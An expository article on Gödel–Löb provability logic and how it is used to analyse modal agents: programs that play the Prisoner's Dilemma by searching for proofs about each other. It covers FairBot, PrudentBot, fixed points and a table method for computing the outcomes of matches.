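# Decidable provability logic and the automated analysis of modal agents

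## Programs that read each other's code, and the logic of provability

A modal agent is a computer program that plays a game against another program and chooses its move by searching for mathematical proofs about what the other program will do. The name comes from modal logic, which adds operators such as "necessarily" or "provably" to ordinary true-or-false reasoning. One modal logic, Gödel–Löb provability logic (GL), describes what a formal theory of arithmetic can prove about its own proofs. GL is decidable, meaning that a computer can determine in finite time whether any given formula is a theorem. GL formulas can describe a modal agent's behaviour, so a computer can work out what any two modal agents do when they play each other. Researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, developed the idea in the early 2010s to study when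 programs can cooperate without a contract or a shared history.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

The game is usually the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used these payoffs, with Row's listed first:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
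|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Column does, Row gets one point more by defecting, and the same holds for Column. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone, yet both players prefer mutual cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that the dilemma depends only on the order of the payoffs: defecting alone beats mutual cooperation, which beats mutual defection, which beats cooperating alone.

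In the 1960s the game theorist Anatol Rapoport discussed an argument for cooperating anyway: two perfectly rational players in the same position will reach the same answer, so each should pick the answer that is better when both pick it. Howard called this "clearly an unusual argument" and preferred not to get into free will and backwards causation to assess it. He replaced the people with programs, using the economist Ken Binmore's picture of players who wear their own code on their foreheads.

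Vladimir Slepnev later set out the resulting game in a draft, *Loebian cooperation, version 2* (2012). Player 1 writes a program A and player 2 writes a program B. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns C or D. The outputs, A(B) and B(A), count as moves in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. This setup undercuts the dominance argument, which compared Row's two moves while holding Column's move fixed. Here, a player who submits a different program may get a different move from the opponent.

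Howard's own solution was a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The program makes this comparison without storing a full copy of itself, which would seem to need a copy of the copy, and so on. It contains its instructions once as instructions and once as quoted text, and checks that the opponent's code consists of the quoted text followed by the same text in quotation marks. Programmers call this trick quining, and Howard printed a 37-line version in BASIC. He also worked out a tournament with five copies of this program and five programs that always defect, in which everyone plays everyone else once. Each defector scores 9 points and each self-recogniser scores 13.

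The economist R. Preston McAfee had found the same solution in an unpublished 1984 paper. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, rediscovered it and proved that two copies of the program form an equilibrium. If a player submits any other program, the comparison fails and the opponent defects. That player then gets at most the payoff for mutual defection, which is lower than the payoff for mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz extended the construction to any finite game. If a combination of strategies gives each player at least the payoff the others could limit that player to, some set of programs plays it in equilibrium.

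In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) named the self-recognising program CliqueBot and called an agent unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Being unexploitable is CliqueBot's chief virtue, but it is also brittle. Howard had already noticed that adding a few spaces to one line of code produces a program that behaves identically but that the original no longer recognises. A population of such programs splits into cliques that cooperate internally and defect against everyone else. A programmer could add a list of acceptable opponents, but then two programs can cooperate only if their programmers anticipated each other. The economist Mikio Nakayama widened the test from identical programs to suitably similar ones, but this also depends on specifying in advance what kind of program to recognise.

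Howard also considered having a program run the opponent's code to see what it does. If both programs try this, A runs B, which runs A, and so on, and neither ever returns a move. A limit on running time stops the regress. A program that simulates N steps can then predict opponents that finish within N steps, but some program with a larger limit can predict the first program in turn. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a newer solution in which programs simulate the opponent but, with some small probability, act without simulating. If that probability is ε at every layer, the chain of simulations ends after 1/ε layers on average.

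A consistency problem underlies the regress. If both players follow the rule "do what the other does", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the rule, and it gives no way to choose between them. If one player copies and the other does the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both rules. A workable theory of programs that respond to each other must give exactly one outcome.

### Proofs in place of simulations

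In 2010 Slepnev posted two puzzles on the forum LessWrong under the title *AI cooperation in practice*. In the simpler one, a program A has access to its own source code and checks every proof up to some enormous length. If it finds a proof that A returns 1, it returns 1; otherwise it returns 0. The puzzle is to work out what A returns. In the harder one, two programs A and B each search for a proof that they return the same value, and each returns 1 if it finds one. Slepnev thought the answer was 1 in both puzzles, and he was right because of a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955.

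A proof needs a formal theory, and the standard choice is Peano Arithmetic (PA). PA has axioms for zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, together with the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA can also express statements about programs, because a fixed coding scheme can turn any text into a number, including a program, a record of its run, or a proof. A statement such as "this program returns C on this input" then becomes a statement about numbers.

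The same coding lets PA reason about proofs. Whether a text is a valid proof can be checked mechanically, so there is an arithmetical formula Proof(p, x) that holds exactly when p is the number of a correct PA proof of the sentence with number x. "Some number p satisfies Proof(p, x)" then expresses that the sentence is provable. For a given sentence φ, logicians abbreviate this to □φ. Levine stresses the easily missed difference between "PA ⊢ φ", which is a claim made about PA from outside that a proof of φ exists, and □φ, which is a sentence in the language of PA and can appear as a line in PA's own proofs.

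Löb isolated three facts that connect the two:

1. If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ. Given an actual proof, PA can verify it.
2. PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). PA can join two proofs into a longer one.
3. PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ. PA can prove, in general form, that provable things are provably provable.

A fourth candidate, □φ → φ, is missing. It means that if PA proves φ, then φ is true, so anyone who trusts PA believes every instance. Löb's theorem determines which instances PA itself can prove.

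### Löb's theorem

By Löb's theorem, if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ. So PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when φ is already a theorem.

Löb's theorem answers a question that the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Kurt Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability and shown that it is unprovable. Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own *provability* is provable. Such a sentence could apparently be either provable and true or unprovable and false, much as "do what the other does" fits two outcomes. But it satisfies □φ → φ by construction, so by Löb's theorem it is provable.

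The proof needs one more tool, Gödel's diagonal lemma, which is quining carried over to arithmetic. For any property that PA can express, there is a sentence B which PA proves equivalent to "B has that property". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the argument in essentially this form. Assume PA ⊢ □φ → φ, and use the diagonal lemma to get a sentence B with PA ⊢ B ↔ (□B → φ). Then PA proves each of the following:

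1. □B → □(□B → φ), from the definition of B and Löb's first two facts.
2. □B → (□□B → □φ), by applying the second fact again.
3. □B → □□B, which is the third fact.
4. □B → □φ, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □B → φ, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. B, because line 5 is exactly what B is equivalent to.
7. □B, from line 6 and the first fact.
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

The assumption enters only at line 5. Everything before it holds for any φ whatever.

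Löb's theorem solves Slepnev's simpler puzzle, at least for a program with no limit on its search. Let φ be "A returns 1". A's code ensures that if a proof of φ exists, A will find it and return 1, and PA can prove this. So PA ⊢ □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ φ, so A finds the proof and returns 1. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length covers the program as Slepnev wrote it. The same reasoning solves the harder puzzle.

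Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The formula □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which means that PA does not prove a contradiction, or in other words that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves this formula, then PA proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

Readers of Slepnev's post immediately ran into this in practice. Suppose program A from the harder puzzle meets an opponent that always returns 0. Then A must also return 0. If it returned 1, it would have found a proof that the two outputs are equal when they are not, and proofs are supposed to be reliable. But this argument seems to be a short proof that both outputs are 0 and therefore equal, so one commenter objected that A should find it and return 1. Slepnev answered that the argument assumes A's proof system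 proves only true statements. People reasoning outside the system may assume this, but A searches for proofs inside the system, and those proofs cannot use the assumption. Several commenters confused truth with provability in similar ways, and much of the thread consists of Slepnev and others explaining the difference.

Some agents need to assume that PA is consistent, which can be added as an axiom. Let PA+0 be PA, and let PA+(n+1) be PA+n with the added axiom that PA+n is consistent, written ¬□…□⊥ with n + 1 boxes. The extra axiom matters even for DefectBot, the program that always defects. PA easily proves that DefectBot defects, but it does not prove that *no PA proof exists* of DefectBot cooperating. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. PA+1 has PA's consistency as an axiom, so it proves that no such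 proof exists. Barasz and colleagues call the distinction between proving that DefectBot defects and proving that no proof of its cooperation exists "essential", and an agent that reasons about what its opponent's proof search will fail to find depends on it.

### The logic GL

Proofs like the one above use very little arithmetic. After the diagonal lemma has supplied B, the remaining steps only shuffle boxes and arrows. GL is the logic of that shuffling. Its formulas contain variables p, q and so on, which stand for whole sentences, along with ⊥, the usual connectives (and, or, not, if–then) and □. Its axioms are:

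- all propositional tautologies;
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B), the distribution axiom;
- □(□A → A) → □A, which is Löb's theorem written as a formula.

There are two rules. From A and A → B, infer B. And if A is a theorem, then so is □A.

Löb's third fact, □A → □□A, can be derived in GL, so it doesn't need to be an axiom. Let B be the formula A ∧ □A. Since □B implies □A, GL proves A → (□B → B). The second rule and distribution then give □A → □(□B → B). The Löb axiom gives □A → □B, and □B implies □□A. Adding □A → A as an axiom, however, would make the system inconsistent. Its instance □⊥ → ⊥ would be a theorem, so □(□⊥ → ⊥) would be one too. The Löb axiom would then give □⊥, and □⊥ → ⊥ would give ⊥.

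The Löb axiom first appeared in print in 1963, in a paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics that did not discuss arithmetic. Whether GL captured everything PA can prove about its own provability in this vocabulary stayed open until 1976, when Robert Solovay proved that it does. Replacing each variable with an arithmetical sentence and reading □ as provability in PA turns any GL formula into a sentence of arithmetic. Solovay's completeness theorem is that GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves the resulting sentence for every choice of sentences for the variables.

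GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every reading of it. GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p, so there must be a sentence for which PA fails to prove the corresponding disjunction, and PA can neither prove nor refute that sentence. But if p stands for 0 = 0, PA does prove the disjunction. Arbital's *Provability logic* explains that when GL does not prove a formula, some reading of it is unprovable in PA, but a particular reading may still be a theorem. A closed formula, one with no variables, has only one reading, so GL proves it exactly when PA does.

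The theorem also holds for a wide range of arithmetical theories besides PA, including much weaker ones, provided they prove no false sentence of a certain simple form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as both a strength and a weakness, since GL does not distinguish between these theories.

### Why a computer can decide GL

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if one procedure always halts with the right answer. Arithmetic is not decidable. A computer can list the proofs of PA, and if a sentence is a theorem, its proof will eventually appear. If it isn't, the list goes on forever, and no general method can tell that no proof will appear.

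GL is decidable because every formula that is not a theorem has a finite counterexample. The counterexample is a possible-worlds model of the kind that the logician Saul Kripke made standard. Such a model has a set of worlds, an accessibility relation between them, and a truth value for each variable at each world. The connectives behave as usual within a world. □A is true at a world if A is true at every world accessible from it. At a world with nothing accessible from it, □A is therefore true for every A, even ⊥.

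In 1971 Krister Segerberg, unaware that GL had anything to do with arithmetic, proved that its theorems are exactly the formulas true at every world of every finite model whose accessibility relation is transitive (whatever is accessible in two steps is also accessible in one) and has no loops. To see why the Löb axiom holds in such a model, suppose □(□A → A) is true at a world w while □A is false there. Then A is false at some world accessible from w. If A is also false at a world accessible from that one, we can move there, and repeat. Because there are finitely many worlds and no loops, we must eventually reach a world v where A is false but true at every world accessible from v. Then □A is true at v and A is false, so □A → A is false at v. But v is accessible from w by transitivity, so this contradicts the assumption that □(□A → A) is true at w.

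Every non-theorem fails at some world in one of these models. For example, □p ∨ □¬p fails in a three-world model, at a world that can access two others, one where p is true and one where p is false. Solovay's proof starts from such a finite counterexample and builds arithmetical sentences that simulate its worlds, so that PA does not prove the corresponding translation of the formula.

Turning this into a procedure requires a bound on the size of the counterexamples a computer must look for, and the argument for the Löb axiom supplies one. Whenever a boxed formula □B is false at a world, there is an accessible world where B is false and □B is true. □B stays true from there on, so it requires at most one new world along any path. No path therefore needs more steps than the tested formula has boxed parts, and no world needs more branches than that. Only finitely many trees remain to check,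 and the formula is a theorem if and only if none of them makes it false.

GL is decidable because it covers only a small part of arithmetic. Its variables stand for whole sentences, and its formulas cannot express the internal structure of those sentences or generalise over numbers. Adding quantifiers over objects makes provability logic undecidable. Valery Vardanyan proved in 1986 that no computer program can even list the valid principles of the resulting logic. Adding quantifiers over propositions to GL also makes it undecidable.

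Provability logic is decidable, but the known methods for deciding whether a formula is a theorem can take exponential time. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that a computer can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, and that it is as hard as any problem with that property. Benja Fallenstein, a coauthor of the 2014 paper, admitted in *A primer on provability logic* that this "sounds pretty bad", but suggested that the formulas of interest might be short enough for it not to matter.

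### From Slepnev's argument to modal agents

Slepnev's 2010 post contains no modal logic. Barasz and colleagues credit his later draft with the first proof that two copies of FairBot, an agent that cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, cooperate with each other. The use of GL grew out of a different project, whose history MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014) reconstructed from interviews. In 2012 Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician in Madison, was trying to formalise a decision theory as an agent called Masquerade. That August Slepnev pointed out a fatal flaw, which again came from Löb's theorem, and in September LaVictoire fixed it by letting Masquerade move up through a series of formal systems.

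LaVictoire gave a tutorial on Masquerade at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, and the participants' attempts to adjust it led to the concept of a modal agent. LaVictoire and Mihály Barasz began looking for a way to verify the agents' moves mechanically, and Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff eventually wrote a program that did so. A draft of the joint paper appeared on LessWrong in June. In December Fallenstein found that the draft had not adequately shown that the moves of two modal agents depend only on their modal formulas. Without that fact, calculations in GL could not establish with certainty how the programs themselves behave. Fallenstein supplied the missing argument, and the revised paper came out in January 2014.

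## Writing an agent as a modal formula

GL works on formulas and a modal agent is a program, so the analysis starts by translating the agent into a formula. Barasz and colleagues define an agent as a formula of PA with one free variable, an open slot for a number. Each agent has a code number, and putting Y's number into X's slot gives a complete sentence about numbers, X(Y), also written [X(Y) = C]. X cooperates with Y if this sentence is true and defects if it is false.

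Although any program corresponds to such a formula, some formulas have no corresponding program. FairBot, taken literally, is an example. It cooperates if a proof of any length exists, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) points out that no program can determine this in general. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), a workshop version of the 2014 paper, therefore describes programs that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers questions about provability. A real program has to stop searching at some proof length. Ignoring that limit saves a lot of bookkeeping, and the authors justify it by noting that Löb's theorem has versions for proofs of limited length.

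The definition of an agent is broad enough to include one that cooperates if and only if PA together with all the axioms of PA+1, PA+2 and so on is consistent. No PA+n can decide whether that agent cooperates. Modal agents are a much smaller class, and for any match between two of them, some PA+n decides the result.

### From words to boxes

Let q be the sentence "the opponent cooperates with this agent". FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves q, so its formula is □q.

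The position of "not" changes a formula's meaning. "PA proves that the opponent defects" is □¬q, while "PA does not prove that the opponent cooperates" is ¬□q. For DefectBot, PA proves □¬q but not ¬□q, a distinction Barasz and colleagues call essential.

PrudentBot's description refers to provability in PA+1, but GL has a box only for provability in PA. PA+1 is PA with one extra axiom, ¬□⊥. Any PA+1 proof of φ can be turned into a PA proof of ¬□⊥ → φ by making that axiom a condition. Conversely, if PA proves ¬□⊥ → φ, then PA+1 proves φ, because ¬□⊥ is one of its axioms. "PA+1 proves φ" can therefore be written as □(¬□⊥ → φ). For PA+2 the condition is ¬□□⊥, which already implies ¬□⊥, so "PA+2 proves φ" becomes □(¬□□⊥ → φ).

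With d for "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot", the four basic agents look like this:

| Agent | Cooperates if and only if | Formula | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always | ⊤ (true) | 0 |
| DefectBot | never | ⊥ (false) | 0 |
| FairBot | PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it | □q | 0 |
| PrudentBot | PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot | □q ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬d) | 1 |

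PrudentBot's second condition makes it defect against CooperateBot, with which FairBot cooperates. Oesterheld explains why this condition needs PA+1. Agents such as FairBot would cooperate with everyone if PA were inconsistent, so PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against anyone, even DefectBot, whereas PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot.

### The definition of a modal agent

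X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ, all of rank below k, and a fully modalized formula φ such that, for every agent Z,

PA ⊢ [X(Z) = C] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(Y₁) = C], …, [Z(Yₙ) = C]).

X's move depends on what Z does against X and against a fixed list of other agents. One formula has to work for every opponent Z, including those that are not modal agents. The equivalence must also be provable in PA, not just true, because X's opponents reason about X inside PA.

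"Fully modalized" means that every variable in φ occurs inside a □, so X can respond to a proof that Z cooperates but not directly to the fact that Z cooperates. Without this condition, "do what the other does" would be an agent with the formula q, and "do the opposite" would be one with the formula ¬q, so some matches would again have two consistent outcomes and others none. The theorems below show that the condition prevents both problems.

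The other agents in the formula must be simpler because each reference creates another match to work out. PrudentBot's move against Z depends on Z's move against DefectBot, and Z's formula may refer to other agents in turn. If agents could refer to others without restriction, such a chain might never end. Each agent therefore has a rank, which is a natural number, and can refer only to agents of lower rank, so every chain stops. Barasz and colleagues compare this solution to Bertrand Russell's theory of types, which blocks paradoxes in set theory by arranging objects in layers.

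### FairBot against itself

Let P be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's formula gives PA ⊢ P ↔ □P. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* observes that this makes P a Henkin sentence, one equivalent to its own provability. The right-to-left direction is PA ⊢ □P → P, so PA ⊢ P by Löb's theorem. Both copies therefore find the proof and cooperate.

An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses this argument in showing that two FairBots form a Nash equilibrium. The remaining step is to check that neither player gains by switching programs. If one player switches to a program that defects against FairBot, PA cannot prove that the program cooperates, assuming PA proves only true statements. FairBot then defects too, so the player loses by switching, just as against CliqueBot.

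The short argument depends on the two players being the same agent, which Barasz and colleagues call "a tidy logical accident". Their main proof uses two separately written programs, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". PA proves each of the following:

1. □A → B and □B → A, from the two programs' definitions.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from line 1.
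3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

The programs don't need to share any text. They can be written in different programming languages and use different schemes for coding sentences as numbers, as long as PA can prove line 1.

Löb's theorem leads to cooperation here only because FairBot looks for a proof of cooperation. An agent that defects if and only if PA proves that its opponent defects seems just as fair, and its formula is ¬□¬q. When it plays itself, the sentence "this agent defects" is equivalent to its own provability, so by Löb's theorem the sentence is provable and both copies defect.

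The proof also works when the two FairBots search for proofs in different formal systems, provided that both systems prove everything some system S proves, S can prove this about them, and Löb's theorem applies to S. For example, let S be PA, and suppose FairBot₁ uses T₁ and FairBot₂ uses T₂. If PA proves B, then T₁ proves B, so FairBot₁ cooperates. Likewise, if PA proves A, then T₂ proves A, so FairBot₂ cooperates. This restores line 4, with □ still meaning provability in PA, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

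Barasz and colleagues give an extreme example in which T₁ is PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, and T₂ is PA+1. The two systems contradict each other, yet the FairBots that use them cooperate. T₁ is consistent by Gödel's second theorem, but its false axiom makes its FairBot exploitable. An opponent with the formula □⊥ cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, so it always defects. T₁ proves that this opponent cooperates, so FairBot₁ cooperates and is exploited. FairBots can therefore cooperate under much weaker conditions on their proof systems than safety requires. A FairBot is unexploitable only if its system proves no false statement about what opponents do.

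### Why a match has exactly one outcome

Löb's theorem settles FairBot against itself, but other pairs of formulas produce other self-referring equations. The fixed point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, covers them all. Suppose p occurs in φ(p, q₁, …, qₙ) only inside boxes. Then there is a formula ψ(q₁, …, qₙ), in which p does not occur, such that

GL ⊢ ψ ↔ φ(ψ, q₁, …, qₙ).

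The formula ψ is a fixed point of φ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem means that self-reference "is not really necessary". Gödel's sentence, for instance, satisfies p ↔ ¬□p. This equation has the fixed point ¬□⊥, so the self-referential sentence is equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent.

Most published proofs of the theorem include an algorithm for computing ψ. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* notes that if p is the only variable, ψ has no variables, so it is a closed formula. The theorem also extends to several equations in several unknowns. A comment under *A primer on provability logic* proves this by solving the first equation for its unknown, substituting the answer into the next, and continuing in the same way.

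Solutions are also unique up to equivalence. Suppose s and t are sentences of arithmetic such that PA proves s ↔ φ(s) and t ↔ φ(t), and let E be the sentence s ↔ t. If PA proves E, then s and t are interchangeable inside boxes. They occur in φ only inside boxes, so φ(s) and φ(t) are equivalent, and hence s and t are too. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA ⊢ □E → E. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ E. The argument fails if a variable occurs outside a box, because replacing s with t there requires E itself, not only □E.

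For a match between modal agents X and Y of rank 0, with formulas φ_X and φ_Y, X's move is a solution of

ψ ↔ φ_X(φ_Y(ψ)).

For agents of higher rank, one first solves the matches against the simpler agents and substitutes the results into the formulas. For example, solving PrudentBot against FairBot requires FairBot's move against DefectBot, which is □⊥. Each step lowers the combined rank of the two players, so the recursion ends.

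The solution is a closed formula ψ, and Barasz and colleagues prove that PA ⊢ [X(Y) = C] ↔ ψ. The sentence [X(Y) = C] comes from the agents' source code, but it satisfies the same equation as ψ, and the equation's solution is unique, so the two are equivalent. Fallenstein found this fact missing from the 2013 draft. A closed formula is either true or false as a statement about PA, so X has exactly one move against Y. The move depends only on the two agents' modal formulas and those of the simpler agents they mention.

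### A fixed point by hand

"Do what the other does" and "do the opposite" had no consistent outcome when they met. Their counterparts in provability logic do have one. FairBot copies any cooperation that PA can prove. Let ContraryBot be the agent with the formula ¬□q, which cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Write p for "FairBot cooperates with ContraryBot" and r for "ContraryBot cooperates with FairBot". Then

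p ↔ □r and r ↔ ¬□p.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives p ↔ □¬□p. The solution takes five steps:

1. p → □p. The sentence p is equivalent to a boxed formula, and by Löb's third fact a boxed formula implies its own provability.
2. p → □□p, from line 1 and the third fact again.
3. p → □¬□p, from the equation.
4. p → □⊥. By lines 2 and 3, if p holds then PA proves both □p and ¬□p, which is a contradiction.
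5. □⊥ → p. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, including ¬□p.

So p is equivalent to □⊥, and r is equivalent to ¬□□⊥. PA is consistent, so □⊥ is false and FairBot defects. PA also does not prove its own inconsistency, so □□⊥ is false and ContraryBot cooperates. With Howard's payoffs, FairBot gets 3 and ContraryBot gets 0.

FairBot defects here even though its opponent cooperates. To cooperate it would need a PA proof of ¬□□⊥, which states that PA+1 is consistent, and PA cannot prove that.

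### One agent under several descriptions

The definition of a modal agent lets φ mention the opponent's moves but not the agent's own. Barasz and colleagues show that nothing changes if φ may also mention the agent's own move inside a box, because the fixed point theorem can eliminate it. This makes it possible to compare agents whose descriptions look quite different. With P for the agent's own cooperation and Q for the opponent's, three proposed conditions are:

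- P ↔ □(P ↔ Q), for Slepnev's 2010 programs, which look for a proof that both players make the same move;
- P ↔ □(P → Q), for an agent by Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, which looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates *if* it does;
- P ↔ □(□P → Q), for an agent based on an idea of James Payor's.

All three are FairBot. Substituting □Q for P in the second gives □Q ↔ □(□Q → Q). The left side implies the right because if Q is provable, so is □Q → Q. The right side implies the left by the Löb axiom. So □Q solves the equation, and by uniqueness every solution is equivalent to it. The forum post *is there only one fairbot* applies this method to Slepnev's and Payor's definitions.

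The descriptions still differ in the proofs they suggest. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) presents a lemma that Payor's condition relies on: if PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x. Here x can be "everyone in the group cooperates". The proof is short and doesn't use Löb's theorem. Since x implies □x → x, a proof of x yields a proof of □x → x. So □x implies □(□x → x), which implies x by assumption. PA therefore proves □x → x, so it also proves □(□x → x), and x follows by the assumption.

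FairBot came up so often that the post raises the question of whether it is the only unexploitable agent of rank 0 that cooperates with itself. A commenter working with Anthropic's model Claude found that it is, among formulas without nested boxes. Up to equivalence, the unexploitable agents of that kind are ⊥, □⊥, □Q ∧ ¬□⊥ and □Q, and only □Q (FairBot) cooperates with itself.

The agent □□Q, which has nested boxes, cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. By Löb's theorem it cooperates with itself, and it is unexploitable as long as PA proves only true statements. But it isn't equivalent to FairBot. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against □□Q, because PA+1 can't prove that □□Q defects against DefectBot. The agent's move there is □□⊥, so PA+1 would have to prove ¬□□⊥, which states PA+1's own consistency.

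### What a modal formula cannot express

Barasz and colleagues call two agents behaviourally equivalent if PA proves, for every opponent, that they make the same move against it. They show that a modal agent treats behaviourally equivalent opponents alike. The only inputs to its formula are sentences about what the opponent does, and if PA proves two such sentences equivalent, swapping one for the other does not change the formula's value.

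This excludes CliqueBot. The diagonal lemma provides a formula of PA that recognises its own code, so CliqueBot is an agent in the broad sense. But if someone reformats its program without changing the text it compares opponents with, the new program makes the same move as the old one against every opponent, and PA can prove this. CliqueBot cooperates with the old program and defects against the new one, so no modal formula describes it. Modal agents therefore cannot have the sensitivity to how an opponent is written that made CliqueBot brittle.

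Behaviour in this sense means what PA can prove about an agent's moves. DefectBot and the agent with the formula □⊥ both defect against everyone, but PA proves this only of DefectBot. An agent with the formula □¬q cooperates when PA proves that its opponent defects against it, so it cooperates with DefectBot and defects against the □⊥ agent.

Modal formulas also cannot quantify over agents. Barasz and colleagues suggest an agent that cooperates if some formal system proves both that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent is unexploitable. Unexploitability is a claim about all possible opponents, which GL cannot express. They left open whether there are tractable ways to study such agents.

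Agents that simulate their opponents also fall outside the class. Oesterheld's ε-grounded Fair Bot cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise runs the opponent and copies its move. The copied move appears outside any box, and GL cannot express the random choice. Oesterheld nevertheless proved that this agent and FairBot cooperate with each other. If PA proves that the ε-grounded agent cooperates, then FairBot cooperates, and so does the ε-grounded agent, since it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the ε-grounded agent cooperates, and both agents therefore cooperate. Oesterheld had to find this proof by hand and also explain how PA can reason about randomness, by treating the random choices as an infinite string of bits that the program receives as input.

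## Computing the outcome of a match

The outcome of a match between two modal agents is a closed formula, and the players' moves depend on whether that formula is true. One way to find out is to compute the fixed point first, as in the five-step calculation for FairBot and ContraryBot. Arbital's *Modal combat* evaluates matches this way. A more mechanical method fills in a table of truth values, row by row, until the rows stop changing, without writing down the fixed point.

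### Filling in the table

The rows are levels, numbered from 0. Each move has a truth value at each level, true for C and false for D. The ordinary connectives work as usual within a level, and □φ is true at a level exactly when φ is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no levels below it, so every boxed formula is true there, even □⊥.

Because the agents' formulas are fully modalized, a move at one level depends only on moves at lower levels, which are already in the table, and it does no harm that each agent's formula refers to the other's move. The procedure is:

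1. Write an equation for each player's move. If a formula mentions the opponent's move against a simpler agent, add the equations for that match too, and continue until no new matches appear. The agents' ranks guarantee that this ends.
2. List all the boxed formulas in the equations. At level 0, mark every one of them true and work out the moves.
3. At the next level, keep □φ true if both □φ and φ were true at the level before. Otherwise mark it false. Work out the moves again.
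4. Repeat step 3 until you reach a level where no boxed formula has changed. The moves at that level are the moves the agents make.

For FairBot against ContraryBot the equations are p ↔ □r and r ↔ ¬□p, where p is FairBot's cooperation and r is ContraryBot's:

| Level | □r | □p | FairBot | ContraryBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | D |
| 1 | false | true | D | D |
| 2 | false | false | D | C |
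| 3 | false | false | D | C |

At level 1, □r is false because r was false at level 0, but □p is still true because p was true there. At level 2, □p becomes false, and ContraryBot switches to C. Nothing changes at level 3, so FairBot defects and ContraryBot cooperates, which agrees with the hand calculation.

Each level describes a hypothetical situation. At level 0, PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At level 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. In general, level n is the situation in which PA+n is the first inconsistent system in the series. All these systems are in fact consistent, so no level describes the real situation. But a match involves only finitely many boxed formulas, and far enough down the table their truth values are the same as in reality.

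### Why the last row gives the real moves

The table is a single chain, which is enough for closed formulas even though the counterexample models for GL can branch. Take any finite model with a transitive, loop-free accessibility relation, and let the height of a world be the number of steps in the longest path that starts there. A world of height n can reach worlds of every height below n, and no others. A closed formula has no variables, so its value at a world depends only on the world's height. ⊥ is false everywhere, and □φ is true at a world exactly if φ is true at all lower heights. The value of a closed formula at any world of height n is therefore its value at level n of the table, and GL proves the formula exactly if it is true at every level. PA proves the same closed formulas as GL, so the same test works for PA. Barasz and colleagues mention the reduction to chains in a footnote,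 as a folk theorem.

The table also gives the right values for the moves without requiring the fixed point. The fixed point satisfies the match's equations at every level, and these equations determine the values at each level from those at lower levels, so the table must match it.

The values in the last row are the real ones. □φ is really true exactly if PA proves φ. This happens exactly if φ is true at every level, and in that case □φ never turns false in the table. So each boxed formula settles at its real truth value, and so does a modal agent's move, since it is a combination of boxed formulas.

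The level at which a move settles also determines how strong a theory is needed to prove it. PA+n proves φ exactly if PA proves ¬□…□⊥ → φ, with n boxes. The formula □…□⊥ is true at the levels below n and false from level n on, so PA+n proves exactly the closed formulas that are true from level n on. If an agent's move settles on D at level 2, then PA+2 proves that the agent defects, and PA+1 does not.

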